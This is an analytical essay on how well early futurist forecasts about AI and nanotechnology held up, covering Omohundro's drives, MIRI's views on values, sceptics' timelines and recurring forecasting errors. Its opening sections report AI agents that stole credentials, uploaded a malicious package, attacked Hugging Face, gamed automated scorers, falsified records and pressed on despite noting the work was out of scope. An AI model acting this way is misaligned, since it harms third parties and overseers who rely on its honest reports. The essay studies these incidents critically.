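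In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When this failed, it found a free email service and then uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, which fifteen systems installed. This closely resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which robs a bank to pay for chess lessons.

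Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement. It now thought the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that let them carry on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

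### How well the predictions fit

Omohundro's main point holds up well. These systems stole credentials and harmed Hugging Face because doing so seemed useful for finishing a task, not because anyone gave them that goal, and they treated other people's property as a resource. His other predictions fit less well.

Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their measure of success from corruption, but OpenAI's agents spent days trying to corrupt theirs. His prediction may still hold if the agents' real goal was to get a passing mark and the scorer was just an obstacle. In that case, though, training had given them a different goal from the one their designers intended. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't have that problem, because its goal really is to win at chess.

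Omohundro also expected systems to protect themselves. Some of OpenAI's agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Several ended their runs early by doing this, sometimes after other agents pressured them. Omohundro had noted that losing one copy matters less when there are many, but he thought each copy would usually still try to survive, since it could be surer of its own commitment than of any other's. Anthropic's models showed even less sign of self-preservation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems.

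None of the agents tried to take over the world or seemed to pursue any goal beyond the tests. Anthropic found no coordination and no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that were not what they appeared to be. The investigators found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed to think about deceiving people.

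In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She argued that agents able to organise like this could have tried to fool human investigators if they had wanted to. Her percentage is an impression, and nobody knows whether the rest would be as easy. One reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description and suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task, which made hiding information and influencing the evaluator useful. That reading is reasonable, but it also matches how Omohundro thought the trouble would start.

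### Do language models refute the argument about values?

Yudkowsky used a story about a genie to illustrate how hard it is to give a machine instructions. You ask the genie to get your mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out, because you forgot to say you wanted her alive and unhurt. He argued that human values are complicated, so a wish that omits any of them can go terribly wrong.

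Modern language models can usually understand what people mean by a request. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should therefore think alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people want, is somewhat easier than they had thought. He distinguished between building something that can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and making an AI care about those judgements. Barnett thought GPT-4 had come close to the first, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, but he did not claim that it cared about those judgements.

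Barnett has good evidence that MIRI had considered both tasks hard. In 2016 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares used the example of the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's order left out most of what Mickey cared about.

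Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately, including human opinions. Soares remembered people saying that an AI could obviously learn about human values by reading Wikipedia, and that the hard part was making it care. MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports them, since it warns that a system able to work out what its operators intend may still not be motivated to do it. Another MIRI researcher conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language so well before it could match people at science.

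That concession matters because if AI had come to understand human values only after becoming superintelligent, people could not safely have used its understanding, since it might already have been deceiving them. A weaker model that understands human values can help to train and check other models. Others replied to Barnett that human-level judgement might not be enough. The harder a machine searches for the highest-scoring outcome, the more likely it is to find one that the judge scores wrongly, and a superintelligence would search very hard.

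The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the second task. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most joined in anyway. One noted that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that the task was impossible and "peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

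Their values had some effect on their behaviour. One agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher to request access to some data, and another vetoed this as social engineering, though both were using a computer that agents had hacked. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that this was unauthorised. So Barnett was right that machines would learn what people value sooner and more easily than MIRI had implied, but MIRI was right that this would not be enough to make them behave well.

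### What the sceptics expected

Most AI researchers of the 2000s did not share these worries, and their forecasts have been no more accurate. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, the organisers asked the audience when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Some of the audience were not researchers, but the answers fit what researchers were saying elsewhere. In 2009 the field's main professional association convened a panel of leading scientists, which reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel did recommend more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, which would have been useful.

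The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a thoughtful version of this view in his 2008 essay *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would arrive in 2045. Aaronson accepted that people might have superintelligent AI "a century hence", but he thought it less likely than enthusiasts did, and he didn't think the possibility justified neglecting war, poverty or climate change. He later spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI.

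Machines still cannot do everything a person can, so it is too early to tell who in the poll was right. If they can by 2030, the Singularity Institute's best guess will have been about 20 years too early, and everyone who chose "more than 50 years" will have been at least 26 years too late.

The sceptics mostly argued about dates, and few of them explained why a capable machine would not behave as Omohundro described. Mark Waser did, arguing in 2008 that intelligent behaviour naturally tends towards ethics. OpenAI's agents give his view some support, because they shared what they learned and made sacrifices for one another, but they showed little such consideration for Hugging Face.

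Knowing the right method did not help much in predicting the date either. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, when most of the field considered them a dead end. When he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he said that until recently he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

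## What did the rankings lead people to do, and when did the order change?

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive first and to end in war, so he tried to build a superintelligence before anyone could build an assembler. Others who shared his fear proposed giving up some research, writing safety rules, or changing the order in which technologies arrived. By 2014, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning mainly about AI.

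### A race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI and called 2005 preferable. The dates were his estimate of how long humanity had before somebody used a more destructive technology, not of when a seed AI was most likely to arrive.

To find the deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if the world carried on at its current pace and none of the others came first. His estimates were about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and effort could speed it up fairly easily. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to speed up, so he ruled it out as a way to escape nanowar.

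He planned to release the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. He expected companies to use it to find bugs and write programs more cheaply, and to improve it for profit. He thought the project would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that it could last three years. He also thought supporters should fight or evade any government attempt to regulate AI, perhaps by moving the project to Australia or China.

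The plan also covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. Yudkowsky wanted engineers to start designing space stations where some people could survive a nanowar, and he wanted a crude seed AI ready to run on the far faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In March 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) told someone who hoped to prevent a nanowar that this was hopeless in the long run. His fear of nanotechnology led him to recommend holding the war off for a couple of years, speeding up the development of those nanotechnology-based computers, and getting them to a few AI researchers, including himself.

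He was also prepared to gamble on what kind of AI he got. A year earlier Yudkowsky had told den Otter that people would do best to create a superintelligence "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. In January 2001 Yudkowsky turned his reasoning into a formula, which amounts to:

chance of survival = a × f × s

Here a is the chance that AI comes before nanotechnology, f is the chance that Friendly AI is possible at all, and s is the chance that the first people to build an AI succeed in making it friendly. "Friendly AI" was his name for an AI with benevolent goals. The formula puts the chance of surviving nanotechnology without AI at zero, because he could not think of any way to develop nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war.

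Hurrying raises the chance of beating nanotechnology (a) but probably lowers the chance of producing a friendly AI (s). Suppose Friendly AI is certainly possible. To use invented figures, a rushed project has a 60% chance of beating nanotechnology and a 30% chance of producing a friendly AI, while a careful project has a 20% chance and a 60% chance. The rushed project gives humanity an 18% chance of survival, and the careful one gives it 12%. But if nanotechnology is fifty years away, both projects will almost certainly finish first, and the careful one gives humanity about twice the chance of survival. Even someone who completely agreed with Yudkowsky about nanowar should have slowed down if she expected nanotechnology that late.

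Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI." Within weeks Yudkowsky marked much of his plan obsolete, because he had come to think a small private team could build the AI without first creating an industry. The team never built it, and the institute cancelled its programming language in 2003.

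### Bostrom's case for early superintelligence

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion more cautiously in his 2002 paper on existential risks. His argument runs as follows:

1. People probably can't prevent the development of a technology with great commercial value, and a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal.
2. They can still influence how fast technologies develop and in what order.
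3. They should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them, a policy he called differential technological development.
4. Superintelligence is dangerous, but humanity will have to face that danger at some point anyway.
5. A superintelligence could advise on policy. It would also speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would follow soon after the first dangerous replicators.
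6. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.
7. It is therefore desirable to get superintelligence early.

Bostrom allowed one main exception. He thought it might be better to develop nanotechnology first if uploading is a safer route to superintelligence than AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

Much of this argument supports developing AI before nanotechnology, but doesn't show how soon to do it. If nanotechnology is decades away, AI will probably come first even if nobody hurries. Bostrom's claim that humanity must face superintelligence eventually is also compatible with facing it later, after more preparation. But waiting is still risky, because a nuclear war or pandemic that a superintelligence might have prevented could happen in the meantime.

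The 2008 Oxford survey gives a rough estimate of the risk from delaying superintelligence. If the dangers are independent and steady, the median answers for everything except AI imply about a 1.3% chance of extinction per decade, or about 0.7% without nanotechnology. Even if a superintelligence would end all these other dangers at once, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.7 percentage points. The participants put that risk at 5%, so the delay would have to remove only about a seventh of it, compared with a quarter if nanotechnology were as dangerous as they thought. Leaving out nanotechnology therefore weakens Bostrom's case for speed by about half, and the rest of his case depends on people making poor use of the extra time.

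The principle of differential technological development has lasted better than this application of it. For biology, Bostrom recommended speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. People who screen DNA orders or restrict funding for risky virus experiments follow much the same principle, though many would have done so without reading him.

The principle doesn't determine which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among them, but someone who thinks superintelligence is the greatest danger can use the same principle to argue for slowing it down.

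### Giving up research, or making rules for it

Joy wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous, which he called relinquishment. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents and proposed inspections and a code of ethics for scientists.

Yudkowsky thought banning these technologies had no good ending. In October 2000 he asked Eugene Leitl, a list member who favoured restrictions, what would count as a "win" once nanotechnology, AI and uploading were illegal. He later added that a ban on AI would have to last for ever, or another generation would face the same problem. That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a temporary one could still be useful if people spent the time making AI safer.

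No government gave up nanotechnology or AI because of Joy's essay. MIRI eventually became an unlikely supporter of relinquishment, and now wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem.

The Foresight Institute preferred safety rules. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, traces them to a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose twelve participants included Drexler and Merkle. The group modeled the rules on the American guidelines on genetic engineering, which privately funded laboratories had kept following voluntarily. Jacobstein argued against broad restrictions on nanotechnology because its main raw material would be carbon, which nobody can control, and because strict rules in democracies might not slow research elsewhere.

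*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the rules in detail. Under these rules, nobody should build a machine that can copy itself in the wild, and designers should encrypt each machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. Designers could also set a fixed date for the machines to stop working. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious".

Zyvex became the first company to endorse the guidelines, in June 2000, but two of its scientists, Freitas and Merkle, had helped write them. In 2003 the guidelines influenced the wording of a US House bill that called for a safety study covering self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law called for the National Research Council to study whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, and this narrower wording disappointed Freitas and Merkle. According to its *Foresight’s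 Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the Foresight Institute has also helped draft international standards since 2005. The working groups deal with terminology, measurement, health and safety, and materials.

The guidelines have not prevented any accidents, because nobody has built a machine that could cause one. Their design rules dealt mainly with accidents, although Bostrom and Yudkowsky were more afraid of deliberate attack. A government making weapons in secret would have little reason to follow voluntary rules.

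### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described how to design an AI with benevolent goals. By his own later account, this was mostly an addition to his old plan rather than a change of priorities. He had believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right and do it, and he worked on friendliness as a precaution in case he was wrong.

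In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky criticises his former self, "Eliezer2001". In 2001 he gave up the idea of an open-source project, but he still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. When he realised that AI could be dangerous, he went back over the standard arguments against relinquishment. He now thinks that admitting the mistake a little at a time let him repair the case for his strategy when he should have abandoned it.

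Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that his view changed in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would really have done. Even after accepting that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he had assumed that the Singularity could not go wrong if people survived long enough to reach it. He decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write the program.

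He wrote this account six years later, and people tend to describe their changes of mind as neater than they were, but the dates broadly support him. In January 2001 he was still telling the list that AI was "much less risky than nanotechnology", and by 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It still intended to build an AI, and in April 2003 he was looking for exceptionally good programmers.

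The purposes the institute gave on its tax forms changed more slowly. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records them:

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying AI and build a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technologies |
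| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, building it only "as necessary" |

Yudkowsky had stopped racing nanotechnology, but others still saw a race between AI projects. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, replied to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that making AI safe would probably take longer than making it powerful, so anyone who insisted on safety first was unlikely to win. Another reader answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the result will be good. Yudkowsky admitted that he used to make Legg's argument. Legg's argument has the same form as Yudkowsky's argument of 2000, with careless AI developers in place of the nanotechnologists.

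### Nanotechnology falls down the list

In May 2014, Sandberg published a list of five threats that put superintelligence one place above nanotechnology. He put nuclear war first partly because it had come close to happening. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis occurs every 69 years and has a one-in-three chance of leading to war, the yearly risk is about one in 200. He thought superintelligence was the danger most likely to "either be massive or just a mirage". He still worried about a nanotechnological arms race, but said nobody could judge how likely nanotechnology was to cause an existential disaster.

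Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. He still preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, for much the same reasons as in 2002. But he now focused mostly on how people could control superintelligence, and saw that as a reason to want more time. He distinguished "state risks", which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from "step risks", which come from making a particular transition. An asteroid strike is a state risk, so waiting twice as long roughly doubles the danger. The arrival of superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and waiting may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

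Open Philanthropy published its skeptical review of molecular nanotechnology the following year and later made AI and pandemics its main priorities among global catastrophic risks. When the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published his own estimates in 2020, AI was clearly first.

### What drove the change?

Yudkowsky changed his mind because an argument about AI led him to stop believing that intelligence would make a machine good. No one had yet built an AI that behaved dangerously, and he does not mention becoming less afraid of nanowar. His 2010 deadline for nanotechnology was still eight years away, so he was not reacting to a missed prediction.

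For the wider group, declining concern about nanotechnology probably mattered more. AI and nanotechnological weapons had tied for first place in the Oxford survey, so removing nanotechnology would have left AI alone at the top. Between 2008 and 2015, the dates that Yudkowsky and Drexler had given for nanotechnology passed without anyone building an assembler. Each missed date made nanotechnology seem less urgent. The only comparably early date for AI that had passed was the Singularity Institute's own.

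Progress in AI reinforced the new order but mostly came too late to cause it. Neural networks had begun to do well at recognising images by 2012, which may have influenced some people. But Bostrom's book had already been out for years by 2017, when MIRI's leaders say they became more concerned that advanced AI might arrive early. They date the much wider public discussion to the success of ChatGPT in 2023.

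Some of the people who moved AI to the top of the rankings had good reasons before there was much news about it, so the change was not just a reaction to the news. But AI also rose partly because a danger that had earlier ranked first had not appeared, which is no evidence that AI itself is dangerous.

### The Extropians meet again

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated online on January 9, 2026. Mindplex published an account of the debate by a writer who describes himself as firmly pro-AI.

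More argued that failing to use advanced AI was the greater risk, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI could help prevent it. Bostrom had already written in 2002 that if the people alive now matter most, a delay long enough for nearly all of them to die would itself be an existential disaster, but he left that question open.

The argument depends on whose lives count. Roughly 40 million people a year, about 0.5% of the world's population, die of age-related causes. If an advanced AI would end those deaths immediately, someone who cares only about people living now should still accept delaying it by a year, provided the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

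Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He argued that nobody understands the inner workings of today's language models, and that a superintelligence built by the same methods would kill everyone. Other participants thought that several imperfect safeguards could together be good enough. Participants also discussed building defences, such as vaccines against engineered diseases, instead of trying to control everything, an approach close to the one Bostrom recommended in 2002.

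Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb the data centres of any country that builds a superintelligence. He would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Bostrom had defended a similar policy for nanotechnology in 2002. He wrote that if a country refused to regulate assemblers and all persuasion failed, other countries would have a responsibility to use force before anyone released a replicator.

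## Which errors of reasoning recur?

Yudkowsky's plans in 2000 depended on a forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by about 2010. Hindsight may make the mistakes in that forecast look more obvious than they were. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment about a city that had decided not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought the risk of a flood had called for precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made no difference.

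Two checks reduce the problem. The first is whether the forecaster wrote down the faulty step and relied on it. If not, the error may be only a plausible story that critics tell afterwards. The second is whether the same reasoning has worked elsewhere. If it has, a critic has to explain what was different this time.

### Passing from "possible" to "soon"

In the 1999 essay that gave the 2010 date, Yudkowsky mentioned "artificial atoms", tiny traps that hold electrons much as an atom does. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he called them the surest sign that nanotechnology was "just around the corner". They were evidence about what physics allows, but they did not provide a way to build an assembler.

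Living cells are good evidence that molecular machines can work. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. But kinesin's existence doesn't help anyone estimate how long engineers will need to design something similar.

A technology that is possible sometimes does arrive soon. When the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a chain reaction could power a bomb, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" The United States exploded an atomic bomb less than seven years later. By then physicists had split uranium atoms, measured how many neutrons came out, and persuaded a government at war to spend about $2 billion. In 1999 nobody had a comparable measurement or budget for an assembler. Yudkowsky's error of inferring "soon" from "possible"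 is clearly established, because he wrote the inference down and his date depended on it.

Psychologists have found a similar fault in people's plans for their own work. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted and a week longer than their worst-case prediction. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation, that planners take an "inside view" based on the details of their own project. For large building works, *From Nobel Prize to project management* recommends an "outside view", which starts from how long similar projects took. This is harder to apply to assemblers, because the forecast depends on which technology they are compared with. Computer chips suggest fast progress, while fusion power suggests decades of delay.

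In 2000 Yudkowsky allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both advance at "a more relaxed rate", but his earlier "no later than 2010" had been a plain forecast. He had also once given AI a 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025, most probably in 2018. By 2008 he was calling that estimate "complete gibberish". The range has turned out to be closer than he expected, but he had no good reason to make it so narrow.

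### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" tested two popular suspicions about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. This is probably wrong, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, soon enough to matter but too late for them to be proved wrong any time soon. This was better supported, since 34 of the 95 predicted dates were 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much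 the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that they had misread a column about whether a prediction relied on expert authority. They had taken it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both men accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again:

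| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but they suggest that the people trying to build general AI were the most hopeful, either because they knew more or because hopeful people choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that old and new predictions look fairly similar, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events.

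### Expecting one breakthrough to remove every obstacle

One recurring error is to infer that a technology will be easy to discover because its description is short. Yudkowsky claimed that 100 kilobytes from the future could give us nanotechnology "overnight". That may be true, since a file that short is quick to copy, but it could still be very hard to discover. There are more than 10^240,000 possible files of that size, and nobody knew how to recognise the right one. He later made the same inference about AI from the small size of the human genome.

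This has been partly tested. In his later story about a hostile superintelligence, the first step is to work out how proteins fold. AI systems can now predict the shapes of most natural proteins well, but no assembler has followed, because many other problems remained. This error is also clear from what he wrote.

But one breakthrough sometimes removes many obstacles. Researchers once treated translation, programming and conversation as separate problems, and training large neural networks on data has led to great progress on all three. Yudkowsky expected a general method, and on this point he was closer to right than Hanson.

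Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress through money and hard work, from "insight", meaning progress that depends on a new idea. They think people can forecast grind fairly well but can hardly predict when an insight will come. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. A forecaster who treats a missing insight as if it were the last bit of grind will give a date that is much too precise.

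### Multiplying too few steps

For nanowar to destroy humanity before AI could save it, at least five things had to be true. Engineers had to be able to build assemblers, and to do so before anyone built a superintelligence. Governments had to turn the assemblers into weapons and then fight. Finally, the war had to kill everyone. Someone who is 80% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones, should put the whole chain at:

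0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A prediction that requires five steps has a 59% chance of coming true if each step is 90% likely given the earlier ones, and a 17% chance if each is 70% likely. Yudkowsky's remarks in March 1999 imply a roughly 43% chance of any disaster before superintelligence. If nearly all of that was nanowar, he needed to be about 84% sure of each step, including that nanotechnology would arrive before superintelligence.

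People often judge a predicted chain of events by how coherent the story is. In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice. Of 88 students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Professional forecasters have made it too. At a congress in the early 1980s, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher estimate for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break.

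The Linda result is solid, but its size depends on how the question is asked. Wong, Cheng and Feldman reproduced it with 1,032 participants, but did not find the effect with a second character, James. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) collects earlier error rates for problems of this kind: 87% when people ranked the statements, 70% when they scored each one out of 100, and 22% when they estimated how many people in 100 would fit. Paying people for correct answers reduces the error slightly, according to *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023). *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* questions whether the usual answer is a mistake, because participants know little about Linda and may suppose the experimenters know more.

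None of this proves that Yudkowsky made the error when reasoning about nanowar. The best evidence that he did is his admission in 2008 that he used to invent overly detailed scenarios "without realizing that every additional detail was an extra burden". Detailed scenarios can still come true. The US National Intelligence Council's 2008 description of a future pandemic mostly did, though the council could draw on SARS, which had already followed a similar path.

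Forecasters can also multiply too many steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at 2%, which is about what six 50% chances multiply to. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to warn that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his main correction, that the probability of each stage must assume the earlier ones have happened. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by Silver's reasoning, Trump would still have had only a 25% chance after passing four stages. Similarly, if someone had built an assembler by 2010, the engineering would have proved much easier than expected, so the weapons would probably have been easier to build too.

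Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several separate dangers will happen, which is the opposite of their error with chains of steps. For example, seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance of at least one. A forecaster can therefore overestimate the chance of nanowar and still underestimate the overall chance of extinction.

### Picturing the future in the style of the day

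The Singularity Institute and Hanson both pictured AI as resembling the AI research around them. The Institute expected programmers to write an AI by hand, as they wrote other software in 2000. Hanson, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about almost everything else, admired a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts.

This affected the institute's forecast, because a program that a few brilliant people could write would need neither a huge budget nor huge computers. The institute also rejected the alternative in writing, so the mistake is clear, but its cause is less certain. The forecaster may have copied the style of the day or had independent reasons that turned out to be wrong.

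Existing tools can also be a good guide. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom correctly expected researchers to map brains by imaging thin slices, a method that already worked on small samples. The institute, by contrast, was relying on a method that had never produced general intelligence.

### Arming the attackers and not the defenders

Bostrom ranked nanotechnological attack first partly because he thought a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a defence against it. Later in the same paper, he listed among the questions he wanted answered how much harder the defence would be to build, so his ranking depended on a quantity he knew he was guessing.

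Still, Bostrom assumed that defenders would have nanotechnology too, but would be ready later than attackers. Defenders have lagged behind nuclear weapons, since no country has ever had a shield that could stop a large missile attack. Covid-19 is a more mixed case. Vaccines arrived extraordinarily fast, about a year after the outbreak, but governments had already reported around 1.5 million deaths. Nobody has built a replicator or a shield against one, so the criticism that Bostrom was wrong is plausible but unproven.

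### Leaving out money and demand

Yudkowsky's 2000 plan to build a superintelligence included a budget, but it started at only $100,000. On nanotechnology, he thought mostly about what governments would gain from finished assemblers, and much less about who would pay for the work leading up to the first one. A chip maker can fund each generation of chips by selling the previous one, but an early result in nanotechnology, such as a chain of four carbon atoms, has no buyers.

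Moravec could safely forecast computer speeds without knowing which companies would build the chips, because many firms were competing to sell faster computers and one could replace another. To recognise such cases, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They thought the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip needed little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. The Nanofactory Collaboration, by contrast, had a single experimental team.

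Lack of money certainly slowed mechanosynthesis, and the early forecasts allowed too little for it, but how many years it cost is guesswork.

### Counting one opinion several times

Suppose a well-informed person is twice as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it is not (an invented figure). Three independent warnings should then raise belief in the danger from 10% to 47%. If all three people are repeating one book, their warnings count as one and should raise it only to 18%.

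The early futurists were far from independent of one another, and the overlap is well documented. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thanks Leslie, Freitas, Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments, and Joy for discussions. The futurists did not usually claim to be independent, so the mistake of treating their agreement as independent confirmation is mostly one for their readers to avoid.

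A small group whose members have all read the same things can still be reliable if they can check the claim. In early 1939 nuclear physicists all read the same reports that uranium atoms could split, but several laboratories repeated the experiment within weeks, which made their agreement strong evidence. Readers of *Engines of Creation* could check parts of Drexler's arithmetic, but nobody could test an assembler.

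### Preferring a good story

Bostrom suspected that fiction distorts people's sense of which futures are realistic. He called this "good-story bias" and recommended lowering one's belief in dramatic scenarios and raising it in dull ones. He gave the example of humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, which would make a poor film because the heroes would have nothing to do. He thought this correction might raise the estimate of total risk rather than lower it.

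Yudkowsky argued that a film about killer robots might distort people's judgment much more than a random number does in experiments on anchoring. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 15 typically answered 25%, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45%, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant.

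It is reasonable to suspect that good-story bias, the tendency to overrate dangers that make good stories, changed the early rankings, but nobody has shown that it did. Joy took his "White Plague" from a novel, yet he also had ordinary reasons to fear engineered disease. Bostrom ranked grey goo, the most dramatic nanotechnological danger, well below deliberate attack. Dramatic fiction is also sometimes right. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard read the year before he thought of the chain reaction. Good-story bias is therefore the weakest item on the list, and almost anyone can use it to dismiss a scenario they dislike.

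There is better evidence for a related bias. In experiments, people who learn that a technology has large benefits tend to rate its risks as lower, even when they learn nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky recalls that when he first thought about these subjects, he feared an engineered virus more than nanotechnology, and AI, his greatest hope, gave him "not the least anxiety". He must mean a time before 1999, because by then he feared nanotechnology most and gave superintelligence even odds of being hostile. He later concluded that the more powerful technologies were also the more dangerous. This is one person's memory, but it is direct evidence that hope shaped his ranking.

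### Errors on the other side

A missed date is evidence against a forecaster's timing, and sometimes against the proposed method, but only weak evidence that something is impossible. Many of the people polled at the 2006 AI conference said machines would never fully simulate human intelligence. Fifty years of broken promises may have encouraged this view, but those promises were mostly about hand-written programs. Similarly, by 2023 the failed forecasts of nanotechnology and the lack of experiments had made mechanosynthesis look nearly dead, three years before CBN published its results. Missed dates count for more when people have tried hard and learned why they failed, so the institute was right to abandon its programming language.

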